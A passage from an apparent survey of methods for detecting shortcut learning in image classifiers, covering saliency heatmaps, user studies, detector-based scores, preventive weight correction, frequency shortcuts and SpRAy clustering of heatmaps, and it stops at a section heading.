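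The heatmaps may still have had some effect. Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps gave the shortcut model a median of 3 and the clean model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. A 3 rather than a 4 means that they had doubts but did not reject the model, and those doubts could be enough to prompt further tests. However, informed participants who saw no explanation rated the shortcut model one point higher than the clean one, so a one-point difference in medians may not mean much.

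Among participants who saw heatmaps, those told about possible shortcuts gave the same median ratings as those who weren't. This is surprising if the main obstacle is not knowing what to look for. The participants judged photographs of dogs, so the study doesn't show how a radiologist would do with X-rays.

A larger study, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), had 1,150 participants and included a husky-versus-wolf classifier that the researchers had biased. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw no explanation, and some saw a map of what stands out in the picture, computed without the classifier. Participants who saw this last kind of map were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than those who saw no explanation. Predicting decisions is a different task from finding an unknown shortcut, but the result suggests that a heatmap that only follows edges can be worse than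 no heatmap.

Other studies measure trust. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can't show whether the students would have noticed a shortcut. High trust can even be a bad sign. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), which is not about image heatmaps, tested whether extra material in explanations could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. According to its title, this material led to unjustified support for such models.

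### When a different heatmap is a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from their similarity scores that heatmaps give no warning of an unknown tag. By their own scale, the scores seem to contradict this conclusion. On images without the tag, the plain gradient heatmaps of the two models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave almost the same range. Only Guided Backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for the two models, with scores of 0.64 to 0.75.

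But a difference between two models' heatmaps is a warning only if it is larger than the usual difference between clean models, since two clean models that start training from different random weights also produce different heatmaps. A similarity of 0.37 would be a strong sign that something was wrong with one of the models if clean models typically had a similarity of 0.9, but not if they typically had 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, so they could have measured the similarity between clean models, but they don't report it.

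An auditor also usually has only one model and no clean version to compare it with. The conclusion may therefore be right, but the similarity scores don't establish it. The user study is better evidence, but its results are mixed.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the similarity score with a test that accounts for ordinary variation. They trained a second classifier, here called the detector, to decide whether a single heatmap came from a shortcut model or a clean one. The score is the detector's accuracy. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing and means the detector found nothing useful in the heatmaps.

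For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models from different random starting weights. They trained the detector on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each. A quirk of one model would not help the detector with models it had never seen, so to do well it had to find a general difference between shortcut and clean models.

The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients. The table shows the detector's accuracy on heatmaps of images *without* the artefact.

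| Artefact the shortcut models had learned | dSprites, class with the shortcut | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, class with the shortcut | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the detector identified shortcut models almost every time, even from a picture that had no artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to the shortcut. The researchers saw no obvious sign in the heatmaps for these pictures that a person could use. They suggest that learning a shortcut for one class can change how a model processes pictures of other classes.

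They also show how little one can learn from a similarity score. In their calculation, artificial heatmaps of pure noise for the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.996, while ideal heatmaps had 0.991. The detector was right 51% of the time on the noise and 82% of the time on the ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the two groups must have computed or scaled the index differently. The noise result therefore shows that the index can't be interpreted without a baseline, but not that a value of 0.37 is meaningless.

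The reply is weaker for *unknown* shortcuts. Each detector learned from 140 models and was tested on models with the same artefact, so an auditor would already have to know the shortcut to build such a detector. A closer test would train the detector on models that rely on squares and stripes, and test it on models that rely on noise. The researchers also adjusted the artefacts to make the models depend on them as much as possible, and simple shapes vary much less than photographs do.

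The two papers are compatible. Heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when the artefact is absent, but nobody has shown that a person can see that evidence.

### When every heatmap looks right

If a stronger shortcut keeps a weaker one out of the top-scoring images, the weaker one still appears further down the list. Linhardt and colleagues consider a case in which no available image contains the shortcut. A company trains a horse classifier on pictures with copyright tags and passes it on without the training data. The user has a small collection of pictures without tags. The classifier labels them correctly and every heatmap highlights the horse, so the user approves a model that will label a picture of a cat as a horse if the picture has a copyright tag.

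This can easily happen with rare artefacts. If the grey frame is as common elsewhere as it is in ImageNet's training images of mountain bikes (2.8%), a random set of 50 mountain bike images has a 24% chance of containing no grey frame. Ranking can't help, because it only reorders the images the auditor already has.

Linhardt and colleagues' remedy doesn't try to find the shortcut. It weakens whatever the model could respond to but hardly ever does on the approved pictures. For each connection in the network, they look for a new weight $w$ that balances two aims:

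$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[(a\,w - a\,w_{\text{old}})^2\big] + \lambda\,w^2$$

Here $a$ is the activation of the neuron that feeds the connection, $w_{\text{old}}$ is the original weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the approved pictures. The first term keeps the connection's contribution close to what it was on those pictures, and with it the heatmaps that the user approved. The second term makes the weight small, so that the network reacts less to anything new. This version leaves out a factor for the rest of the network, which drops out if it is independent of $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = c\,w_{\text{old}}$, with

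$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1. A neuron that responds to horses might have an average squared activation of 9 on the approved pictures, so its $c$ is 0.9 and it keeps most of its influence. A neuron that responds to copyright tags might have an average squared activation of 0.01, so its $c$ is about 0.01. If a tag later raises that neuron's activation to 3, the network receives only 0.03.

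The formula fails when the same neurons respond to both horses and tags. Suppose one neuron's activation is the horse signal plus the tag signal, and another's is the horse signal minus the tag signal. Both are active on pictures of horses without tags, so both keep their influence. But their difference depends only on the tag, and it is always zero on the approved pictures.

A second version of the method therefore applies the formula to combinations of neurons. It uses principal component analysis to find the combinations that vary most across the approved pictures, and it weakens the combinations that hardly vary. In this example, that removes the tag signal and keeps the horse signal.

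The user still has to choose $\lambda$ without being able to measure the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest setting that lowers accuracy on the approved kind of picture by no more than 5%. In most of their experiments, they used 700 correctly classified pictures per class, all without the artefact, and then added the artefact to every test picture.

The results varied from one task to another:

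- On handwritten digits, where a mark of three pixels accompanied 70% of the eights, adding the mark to every test picture cost the original model about 30% of its accuracy. After the correction, the mark made almost no difference.
- On skin lesions with coloured patches, the second version improved accuracy on patched pictures by more than 10 percentage points, but didn't remove the effect completely. Retraining the model on pictures without patches hardly improved it at all.
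- On ImageNet cartons with watermarks, the second version was the most robust method in two of three tasks. In the third, retraining did better.
- On mountain bikes with grey frames, no method improved on the original model. The researchers suggest that the frame had so little effect that removing it was not worth the lost accuracy.

The method also works on text. A stock sentence appeared at the end of a quarter of the positive reviews used to train a film review classifier, and the classifier learned it as a shortcut. When the researchers added the sentence to every test review, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The corrected classifier's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.8%.

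The method can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature that is rare in the approved pictures. In a test on portraits of celebrities, Linhardt and colleagues corrected a model that detects blond hair, using only pictures in which the heatmap highlighted the hair. The original model had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. The corrected model relied on collars much less, and it found more of the blond people among men and people wearing neckties. But it found fewer among people in hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the model needs indirect clues.

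The corrected model also comes without an explanation of what was wrong with the original. The user doesn't find out whether the original had a shortcut, and so can't check whether the correction removed it.

### Tracing an error to the training images

Someone with the training data can look for the missing artefact there. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner. The test pictures had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. A Grad-CAM heatmap of one of these errors highlighted mainly the sheep. It couldn't show that the missing square caused the error, because a heatmap can only highlight what is in the picture.

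Their method looks for the training pictures that matter most to the error and draws a heatmap on those. It scores each training picture by the cosine similarity of two gradients:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

$L$ is the loss on one picture, and $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how that loss changes with each of the network's weights. A score near 1 means a small training step on the training picture would also reduce the loss on the test picture, and a negative score means the step would increase that loss. The heatmap is the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture, so it shows which of those pixels most affect the score.

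For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. This did not require a test image with the artefact in it, unlike the ranking of training images that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

Bacha and George tested whether the highlighted pixels matter, using 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures. They kept the 20% of pixels highlighted most strongly in the training picture, replaced the rest with an average colour, and took one more training step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead.

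In another experiment, they varied the proportion of dog training pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%, then tested the network on ships with the patch. As that proportion rose, the network misclassified more of the ships, and a growing share of the brightest pixels in the training pictures fell on the patch.

Neither experiment included a network trained with the patch spread evenly over the classes. Some of the brightness could therefore come from the patch's strong colour and sharp edges, as it does in ordinary heatmaps.

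An auditor with the training data might not need this method to find an artefact as obvious as the red square, because looking at a few training pictures of sheep would reveal it. The method is probably more useful for rare artefacts, since it starts from an actual error and picks out the relevant pictures from thousands. An auditor can't use it in the case Linhardt and colleagues consider, where the user never receives the training data.

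### Blur and brightness

Some shortcuts are present in the inspected images but are not objects that a heatmap could point to. Blur, for example, is a relationship between neighbouring pixels, which differ less than they would in a sharp picture, so no single pixel can be blurred.

A small example shows what this does to Integrated Gradients. Suppose a classifier detects blur by comparing two neighbouring pixels:

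$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

In a blurred picture, both pixels might be 0.5, so the output is 1. The output for the black baseline is also 1, because its two pixels are equal too. The heatmap's values must add up to the difference between these outputs, which is zero, and in fact both pixels get zero. In a sharp picture with values of 1 and 0, the output is 0, and the bright pixel gets −1. The heatmap is therefore blank for the blurred picture, which has the shortcut, and marks an edge in the sharp one, which doesn't.

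If the baseline were a sharp pattern instead of a black picture, the two blurred pixels would share the attribution. But an auditor would choose such a baseline only if they already suspected blur.

The heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' study did poorly on blur even when the images contained it. Across all four methods and all three datasets, their similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.13 to 0.35 for blur, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's appendix also gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same measurement that another table lists as 0.21 (plain gradients on hand X-rays).

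A perfect heatmap would not have revealed the blur either. The blur covered the background, so the heatmap would have highlighted the whole background. An auditor would probably conclude that the model recognises a breed of dog by its surroundings, and might test this by swapping one sharp background for another, which would miss the effect of the blur.

Brightness is harder still, because it can affect every pixel equally. Suppose a classifier's score is the average brightness of the picture. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel its own brightness divided by the number of pixels, so the heatmap is a greyscale copy of the picture. If the picture shows a white dog on a dark carpet, the dog is bright in the heatmap, and the classifier appears to rely on the dog. The plain gradient is the same at every pixel, so its heatmap is uniform.

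Clark and colleagues could measure how much their models relied on lightness only because they had stored it separately from hue and saturation. An ordinary heatmap gives each pixel one value for everything about it, including its colour, its brightness and the object it belongs to.

Intervention tests still work for blur and brightness, but someone has to think of trying them. The preventive correction doesn't require anyone to think of the shortcut first. Linhardt and colleagues repeated their digit experiment using blur, a colour shift and the removal of the lower part of the digit as shortcuts. Weakening single neurons reduced accuracy in all three cases, probably because these changes affect many neurons slightly, while a mark in the corner affects a few neurons strongly. Weakening combinations of neurons kept accuracy high for every kind of shortcut.

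### Frequency shortcuts

A computer can rewrite any picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own fineness and direction. Coarse waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fine waves carry edges and texture. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Each wave covers the whole picture, so the shortcut has no location.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* by Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) introduced a way to search for such sets in large datasets. They divide the range of frequencies into blocks and choose 60% of the blocks at random. They remove all other frequencies from a set of training pictures and measure how well the model still recognises each class. After many random choices, they keep the best choices for each class, divide those blocks into smaller ones and repeat the process. Each stage keeps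 60% of the frequencies left by the stage before, so about 5% remain after six stages.

The final step is to filter test pictures in the same way and count how many the model still classifies correctly. The clearest case on ImageNet was the class "window screen", where ResNet18 recognised 66% of the original pictures and 94% of the filtered ones, which had about 95% of their frequencies removed.

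An earlier method removed one frequency at a time and missed many of these sets, because the frequencies in a set work together. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes and the earlier method for two. For the class "ox", the model recognised 90% of the pictures filtered by the new search and 2% of those filtered by the earlier method. The new search still took 220 hours on ImageNet, though the researchers estimate that the earlier method would have needed 8,500.

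Heatmaps are unlikely to reveal a frequency shortcut because most of these shortcuts correspond to textures, and the texture is usually on the object. A heatmap for "window screen" that highlights the screen looks right whether the model recognises a screen in a window frame or responds to any fine mesh.

However, the mesh may not be a shortcut. Mesh is part of a window screen, just as stripes are part of a zebra, another class for which the search found a strong frequency shortcut. By the definition of a core feature, a model that uses either is using the right evidence, though perhaps too little of it. The 94% also counts only pictures of window screens, so it would be just as high if the filter made pictures of other classes look like mesh and the model called those "window screen" too.

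On other datasets, the researchers found that models generally did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes, including when the pictures had noise or other distortions that preserve texture. On cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of the objects, where the texture is different, the models did worse on the classes with shortcuts. So whether relying on a texture is a fault depends on which pictures the model will have to classify.

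### The edge of the brain

In a brain-scan study, the heatmaps pointed to a place, but two features could explain why. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, trained networks to distinguish 990 MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex. They suspected skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which software removes everything in the scan except the brain. This leaves a sharp artificial edge where the brain meets the blank background.

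Average accuracy was 71% on full scans and 82% on skull-stripped ones. The researchers then turned every point in the stripped scans either black or white, which removes the texture of the brain tissue and leaves only shapes. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% at the three brightness thresholds they tried. The networks therefore needed little or none of the tissue texture, which many researchers had assumed was important. In the LRP heatmaps, relevance was concentrated at the tissue boundary.

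Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect and name both loss of brain volume and features introduced by skull-stripping as the main contributors. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a network that measures the brain's outline may be using a core feature. But if the stripping software cuts slightly differently around a diseased brain, the network may instead be using an artifact of the software. Either would make the heatmap bright at the brain's edge.

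The accuracy figures are inconclusive. When the researchers applied the highest of the three thresholds to full scans, without skull-stripping, accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement was therefore possible without the stripping software, perhaps because a small network learns more easily from a simpler picture. But the lower thresholds gave only 63% and 73%, and accuracy varied by about 5 percentage points between training runs, so this comparison is also uncertain. The researchers had also chosen the network's size using skull-stripped scans, which may have put the full scans at a disadvantage.

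A more direct test would be to strip the same test scans with a different program and compare the predictions. Most predictions should stay the same if the network relies on the size and shape of the brain, but many should change if it relies on how one program cuts the edge.

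## Grouping the heatmaps of a whole class

Auditing only the top-scoring images leaves most of each class unexamined. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) covers every image in a class by grouping those with similar heatmaps, so a person can inspect a few groups rather than hundreds of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in the study that exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures as a shortcut.

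### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. Theirs were grids of 20 by 20 numbers, though grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most similar to it. The result is a similarity graph.
4. Work out from the graph how many groups there are and which heatmaps belong to each.
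5. Have a person look at each group and decide what its heatmaps have in common, and whether that feature should matter.

The fourth step relies on the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

Here $W$ has a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. To see why, we can give every heatmap in one such group the value 1 and all the others 0. For each heatmap in the group, multiplying these values by $L$ gives its number of links minus its number of links within the group, which is zero because all its links are within the group. The result is also zero for every heatmap outside the group.

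Real groups are rarely this separate. Suppose six heatmaps form two groups of three, with links between all members of the same group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If one link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. When groups overlap a lot, the jump disappears and the analyst has to choose the number of groups.

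The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm can use these coordinates to group the heatmaps. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can also plot the heatmaps as points in two dimensions, with similar ones close together.

### Why a rare strategy can form a group

SpRAy doesn't choose images by class score, so it can reveal a shortcut even if the shortcut doesn't move images up the ranking. In the earlier example of two shortcuts in a class of 1,000 images, the weaker one occurred in 100 images but in only about 2 of the top 20. SpRAy would include all 100. If their heatmaps resemble one another more than those of the rest of the class, they will link mostly to one another and form a group.

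The group can be small. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked each heatmap to its $\log n$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of images. For a class of 1,000 images, that is about 7 neighbours. Eight nearly identical heatmaps could therefore be one another's nearest neighbours, so the heatmaps for a shortcut in about 1% of the class could in principle form their own group. But the shortcut has to change these heatmaps noticeably and consistently. If the object still dominates them, they will be scattered among the rest of the class.

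### Tags, water and blue borders

SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the horse pictures. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

Heatmaps partly follow whatever stands out in a picture, so heatmaps with bright tags could have formed a group even if the classifier ignored the tags. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues found only one main group when they grouped the heatmaps of the neural network that hardly reacted to the tag, and again when they grouped the pictures themselves. This is good evidence that the tag groups came from the classifier, although the researchers used different versions of LRP for the two models.

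They also ranked the 20 classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero when the heatmaps split clearly into groups. For the classifier that used the tag, "horse" came first and "boat" second. The classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them, and the boats themselves counted as evidence against the class.

SpRAy's most useful discovery was a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding at the top and bottom of the picture. These heatmaps came from the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that some highlighted these strips.

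They tested the strips by filling them in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures of other things, plain strips at the top and bottom raised the score more than plain strips at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves, so the strips were only a secondary shortcut.

### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

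Reading the eigenvalues class by class is practical for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a separability score:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

$\mathbb{K}$ is a set of ways to divide the class's heatmaps into groups, and $R(C)$ measures how cleanly one division, $C$, separates them. $R(C)$ is high when the centres of the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. Averaging over many divisions avoids the need to choose one number of groups.

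When applied to a VGG16 network, this method gave the class "laptop" a strikingly high score because of a large group of almost identical images. The images showed the same computer-drawn laptop lid from the same angle, with different patterns printed on it. Other groups contained a watermark on garbage trucks, two watermarks on cartons, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked for artefacts in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, classes with artefacts tended to score higher. Within the other two sets, the order was close to random, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained an artefact. The result for the 63 random classes is discouraging because they represent ImageNet as a whole. The researchers attribute this result to the small number of artefacts in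 those classes. They also judged what counted as an artefact using their own understanding of what each class should contain.

Even a clear group of heatmaps doesn't prove that the model depends on the artefact. When the researchers pasted the garbage-truck watermark onto every validation image, accuracy hardly changed, even though the watermark was bright in the heatmaps. The cut lines of a jigsaw puzzle did make accuracy fall sharply, but they are arguably a core feature of that class, so a person still has to decide whether relying on them is a fault.

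Anders and colleagues also worked with skin lesions and faces, but those experiments test how to remove a shortcut, not how to find one. They already knew about the coloured patches in the skin lesion images. For the faces, they hand-picked pictures of men with and without shirt collars. A gender classifier used the collars as evidence for "male".

To remove an artefact, the researchers look for a direction in the internal features that separates images with the artefact from images without it, and then give every image the same value along that direction. In one layer of the skin-lesion network, adding the patch direction to every image lowered the average confidence in the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the correction restored it to 0.96. This recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same direction to lower the confidence and to restore it. On the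 faces, the collar direction also captured uncovered ears, and the correction reduced overall accuracy.

### The coloured digits

A planted shortcut allows a stricter test, because researchers can measure directly whether each model learned it. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they tinted 20% of the training images of one digit and left everything else white. They then tinted all the validation images and recorded how often the network predicted the digit that had been tinted in training.

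For SpRAy, they kept separate heatmap values for red, green and blue. Adding the three together, as people often do for display, could have hidden the tint. They divided the heatmaps of the tinted digit into two groups and computed the separability score. The table gives the results for the nine networks they discuss individually.

| Digit tinted in training | Separability score | Effect of tinting every validation image |
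|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | High | Accuracy below 30%, with a strong tendency to answer with the tinted digit |
| 1 | High | Comparatively little confusion |
| 2, 4 | Low | Little or no sign that the network had learned the tint |
| 8 | Close to 0 | A fairly strong tendency to answer "8" |

SpRAy missed the shortcut in the network for the digit 8, and the researchers don't explain why. In a real audit, the low score for 8 would look just as reassuring as the low scores for 2 and 4. SpRAy made the opposite error with the network for the digit 1, where the heatmaps split clearly even though the tint misled the network relatively little.

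### Artefacts that move

The horse tag formed two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that a watermark that appears in different places would probably produce a separate group for each place.

Suppose two shrunken heatmaps are blank except for one cell with the value 1, where the watermark is. The distance between them is 0 if the watermark is in the same cell in both, and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if the cells differ, however far apart they are. The distance from either heatmap to a blank one is only 1, so a heatmap with the watermark on the left is closer to one with no watermark than to one with the watermark on the right. A coarser grid helps only if the watermark's position varies slightly between images.

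Hinns and Martens propose averaging the heatmap over named parts of the picture instead. A second model outlines parts such as "mane", "eyes" and "watermark", and a table lists the average value of each part over many pictures, so it doesn't matter where a part appears in each picture. In their test with planted watermarks, "watermark" had the highest average, 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for "mane". But the outlining model worked from a list of 12 parts per class, which ChatGPT had suggested and the researchers had edited, so the table leaves out any artefact that isn't on the list.

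### Grouping by internal features

Another way to deal with movement is to group images by relevance at an inner layer of the network. LRP passes the score back one layer at a time, so it can stop there and record how much relevance each feature map receives. If one map responds to watermarks, its total relevance is similar wherever the watermark is. Grouping this way can also separate features that overlap in the picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture. However, a person can't view the result as a heatmap on the picture, and has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

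The analyst also has to choose a layer. Anders and colleagues found that the laptop lids, and the grey frames around mountain bikes, separated best at the level of pixels, but the class "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer. At that layer, they divided the images into 32 groups and left out one group at a time to see which contributed most to the separability score. The two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so someone who looked only at the most distinct group would have missed the problem in the third, which showed men's upper bodies.

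Internal features may reveal less when relevance is left out. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They then looked for outliers along the direction in which the internal features varied most, but this identified the patched images little better than guessing. The same method worked perfectly when the patched images came from other classes and were falsely labelled "airplane", presumably because those images differed from real aeroplanes in more than the patch. However, Anders and colleagues don't report whether the first network had learned to use the patch, so there may have been little to find.

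### An independent test

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five two-class datasets in which the presence of the shortcut in each image was known. The shortcuts were background brightness in artificial pictures of squares, the boldness of a watermark on pictures of smiling and unsmiling faces, gender in pictures of people with blond and other hair, the stain colour of tissue from two hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles.

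Each dataset has four groups of images, one for each combination of class and presence or absence of the shortcut. For every dataset except the follicles, the researchers made two versions with 1,000 images each. In one version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, which left two rare groups of 10 images each. In the other, half the images of one class had the shortcut, but only 10 images of the other class did. The follicle data were naturally imbalanced, with 8% and 10% of images in the two rarer groups.

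Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead drew the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps, after trying many layers and settings. Even then, they got usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. They got none for the hair pictures, which had the most complex shortcut.

Four of the correction methods in the study need these labels. One retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and another gives more weight to groups with many errors. The other two estimate the shortcut's direction in the internal features and either suppress it or penalise the model for responding to it. The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to the rare groups belonged there, and the average accuracy gain from the four methods. The gain is in percentage points, with all four groups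 counting equally.

| Dataset | Correct images in SpRAy's rare groups | Gain with true labels | Gain with SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 100% and 82% | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| Squares, one rare group | 100% | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 20% and 58% | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Tissue, one rare group | 82% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Follicles | 76% and 63% | 7.1 | 1.7 |

Of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the group with a bold watermark, only 6 (20%) belonged there. Excluding the squares, SpRAy's labels gave an average gain of 3.5 points, less than half the 7.4 points from the true labels. The small advantage of SpRAy's labels in the first row is probably noise. The researchers chose settings using validation sets with only two images in each rare group, and one method's accuracy in that row differed by 7 points between two almost identical sets of labels.

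A fifth method, which needs no group labels, had the highest accuracy in six of the nine cases. It edits pictures until the model's answer changes, and a teacher then checks whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label. In these experiments, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

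Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have found the same groups. But some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have exposed other real shortcuts that arose by chance in a small dataset. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared in only one class, and it grouped hair pictures by background colour. The researchers had no labels for either feature and didn't test whether the models relied on them.

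## Searching a class one feature at a time

Unlike SpRAy, which divides a class's images into groups, another approach divides the class score into the contributions from internal features that sum to it. An auditor can then rank the images by one contribution at a time and inspect the top of each list. This can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the top of the overall list because stronger features determine which images score highest.

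### Three images and two rankings

Suppose the class "hummingbird" has only three training images, and its score is a contribution from the bird plus a contribution from the feeder.

| Image | Bird | Feeder | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a hummingbird | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Distant hummingbird | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An auditor who looks only at the image with the highest class score sees the close-up, and a good heatmap of it highlights the bird. Ranking by the feeder's contribution puts the second image first. The two approaches differ only in whether they rank images by the class score, which is a sum of feature contributions, or by each contribution separately.

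The same holds for the earlier class of 1,000 images, where a 2-point shortcut kept a 1-point shortcut out of the top 20. If an internal feature responded only to the weaker shortcut, all 100 images with that shortcut would be at the top of the feature's list, and looking at five of them would be enough to find it.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 internal features, so making one list per feature for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes produces about two million lists, too many to inspect. The search therefore has to choose a few features per class, and that choice determines which shortcuts it can find.

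### Ranking neurons and taking a vote

Singla and Feizi treated neurons in an adversarially robust ResNet-50 as separate features. For each class, they kept the five neurons with the largest average contribution. They studied 232 classes, most of which networks classified especially well or especially badly, so they had 1,160 class-neuron pairs to judge.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, out of those the model assigned to the class. Each image came with a heatmap and a copy amplified by the feature attack that distinguished the wires from the cougar. A second panel showed the name and definition of the class and three ordinary pictures of it. The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became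 the label.

They labelled 160 of the 1,160 neurons as shortcuts, in 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were shortcuts. The neurons ranked fourth and fifth were shortcuts more often than those ranked higher, so looking at more than five neurons per class would probably have revealed more shortcuts.

The reasons workers had to give for their answers show that they relied mainly on the heatmaps. They used the word "highlighted", the label for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. These heatmaps are simpler than the ones an auditor draws for a class score because they don't require gradients. Each is the neuron's feature map, enlarged to the size of the picture, and shows where the neuron is active.

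Once people have labelled a neuron, researchers can apply the label to many more images. For each shortcut, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activated the neuron most, about 5% of the class. Other workers compared the heatmaps of the five images with the highest activation among these 65 and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 shortcuts (95%), most workers said that both sets highlighted the same thing. The 95% is a share of shortcuts, not of images, and the workers did not see the other 55 images for each shortcut.

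*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 shortcuts in 357 of them. The paper also checked much longer lists, with the top 260 images for each neuron, or 20% of the class. The highlighted attribute stayed the same for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the shortcuts. One likely reason is that some shortcuts occur in less than 20% of a class's images, so the top 260 include images without them.

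Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions to find out whether ordinary models use the same features. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of "drake" images correctly. Noise on any of the shortcut regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some shortcut lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did. Averaged over all classes, though, four ordinary models lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on shortcuts.

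This is a kind of removal test, so it can't show that water without a duck would make the model answer "drake". Neuhaus and colleagues raise this objection, and they designed their own search to find only shortcuts that can trigger a class by themselves.

### Principal components instead of neurons

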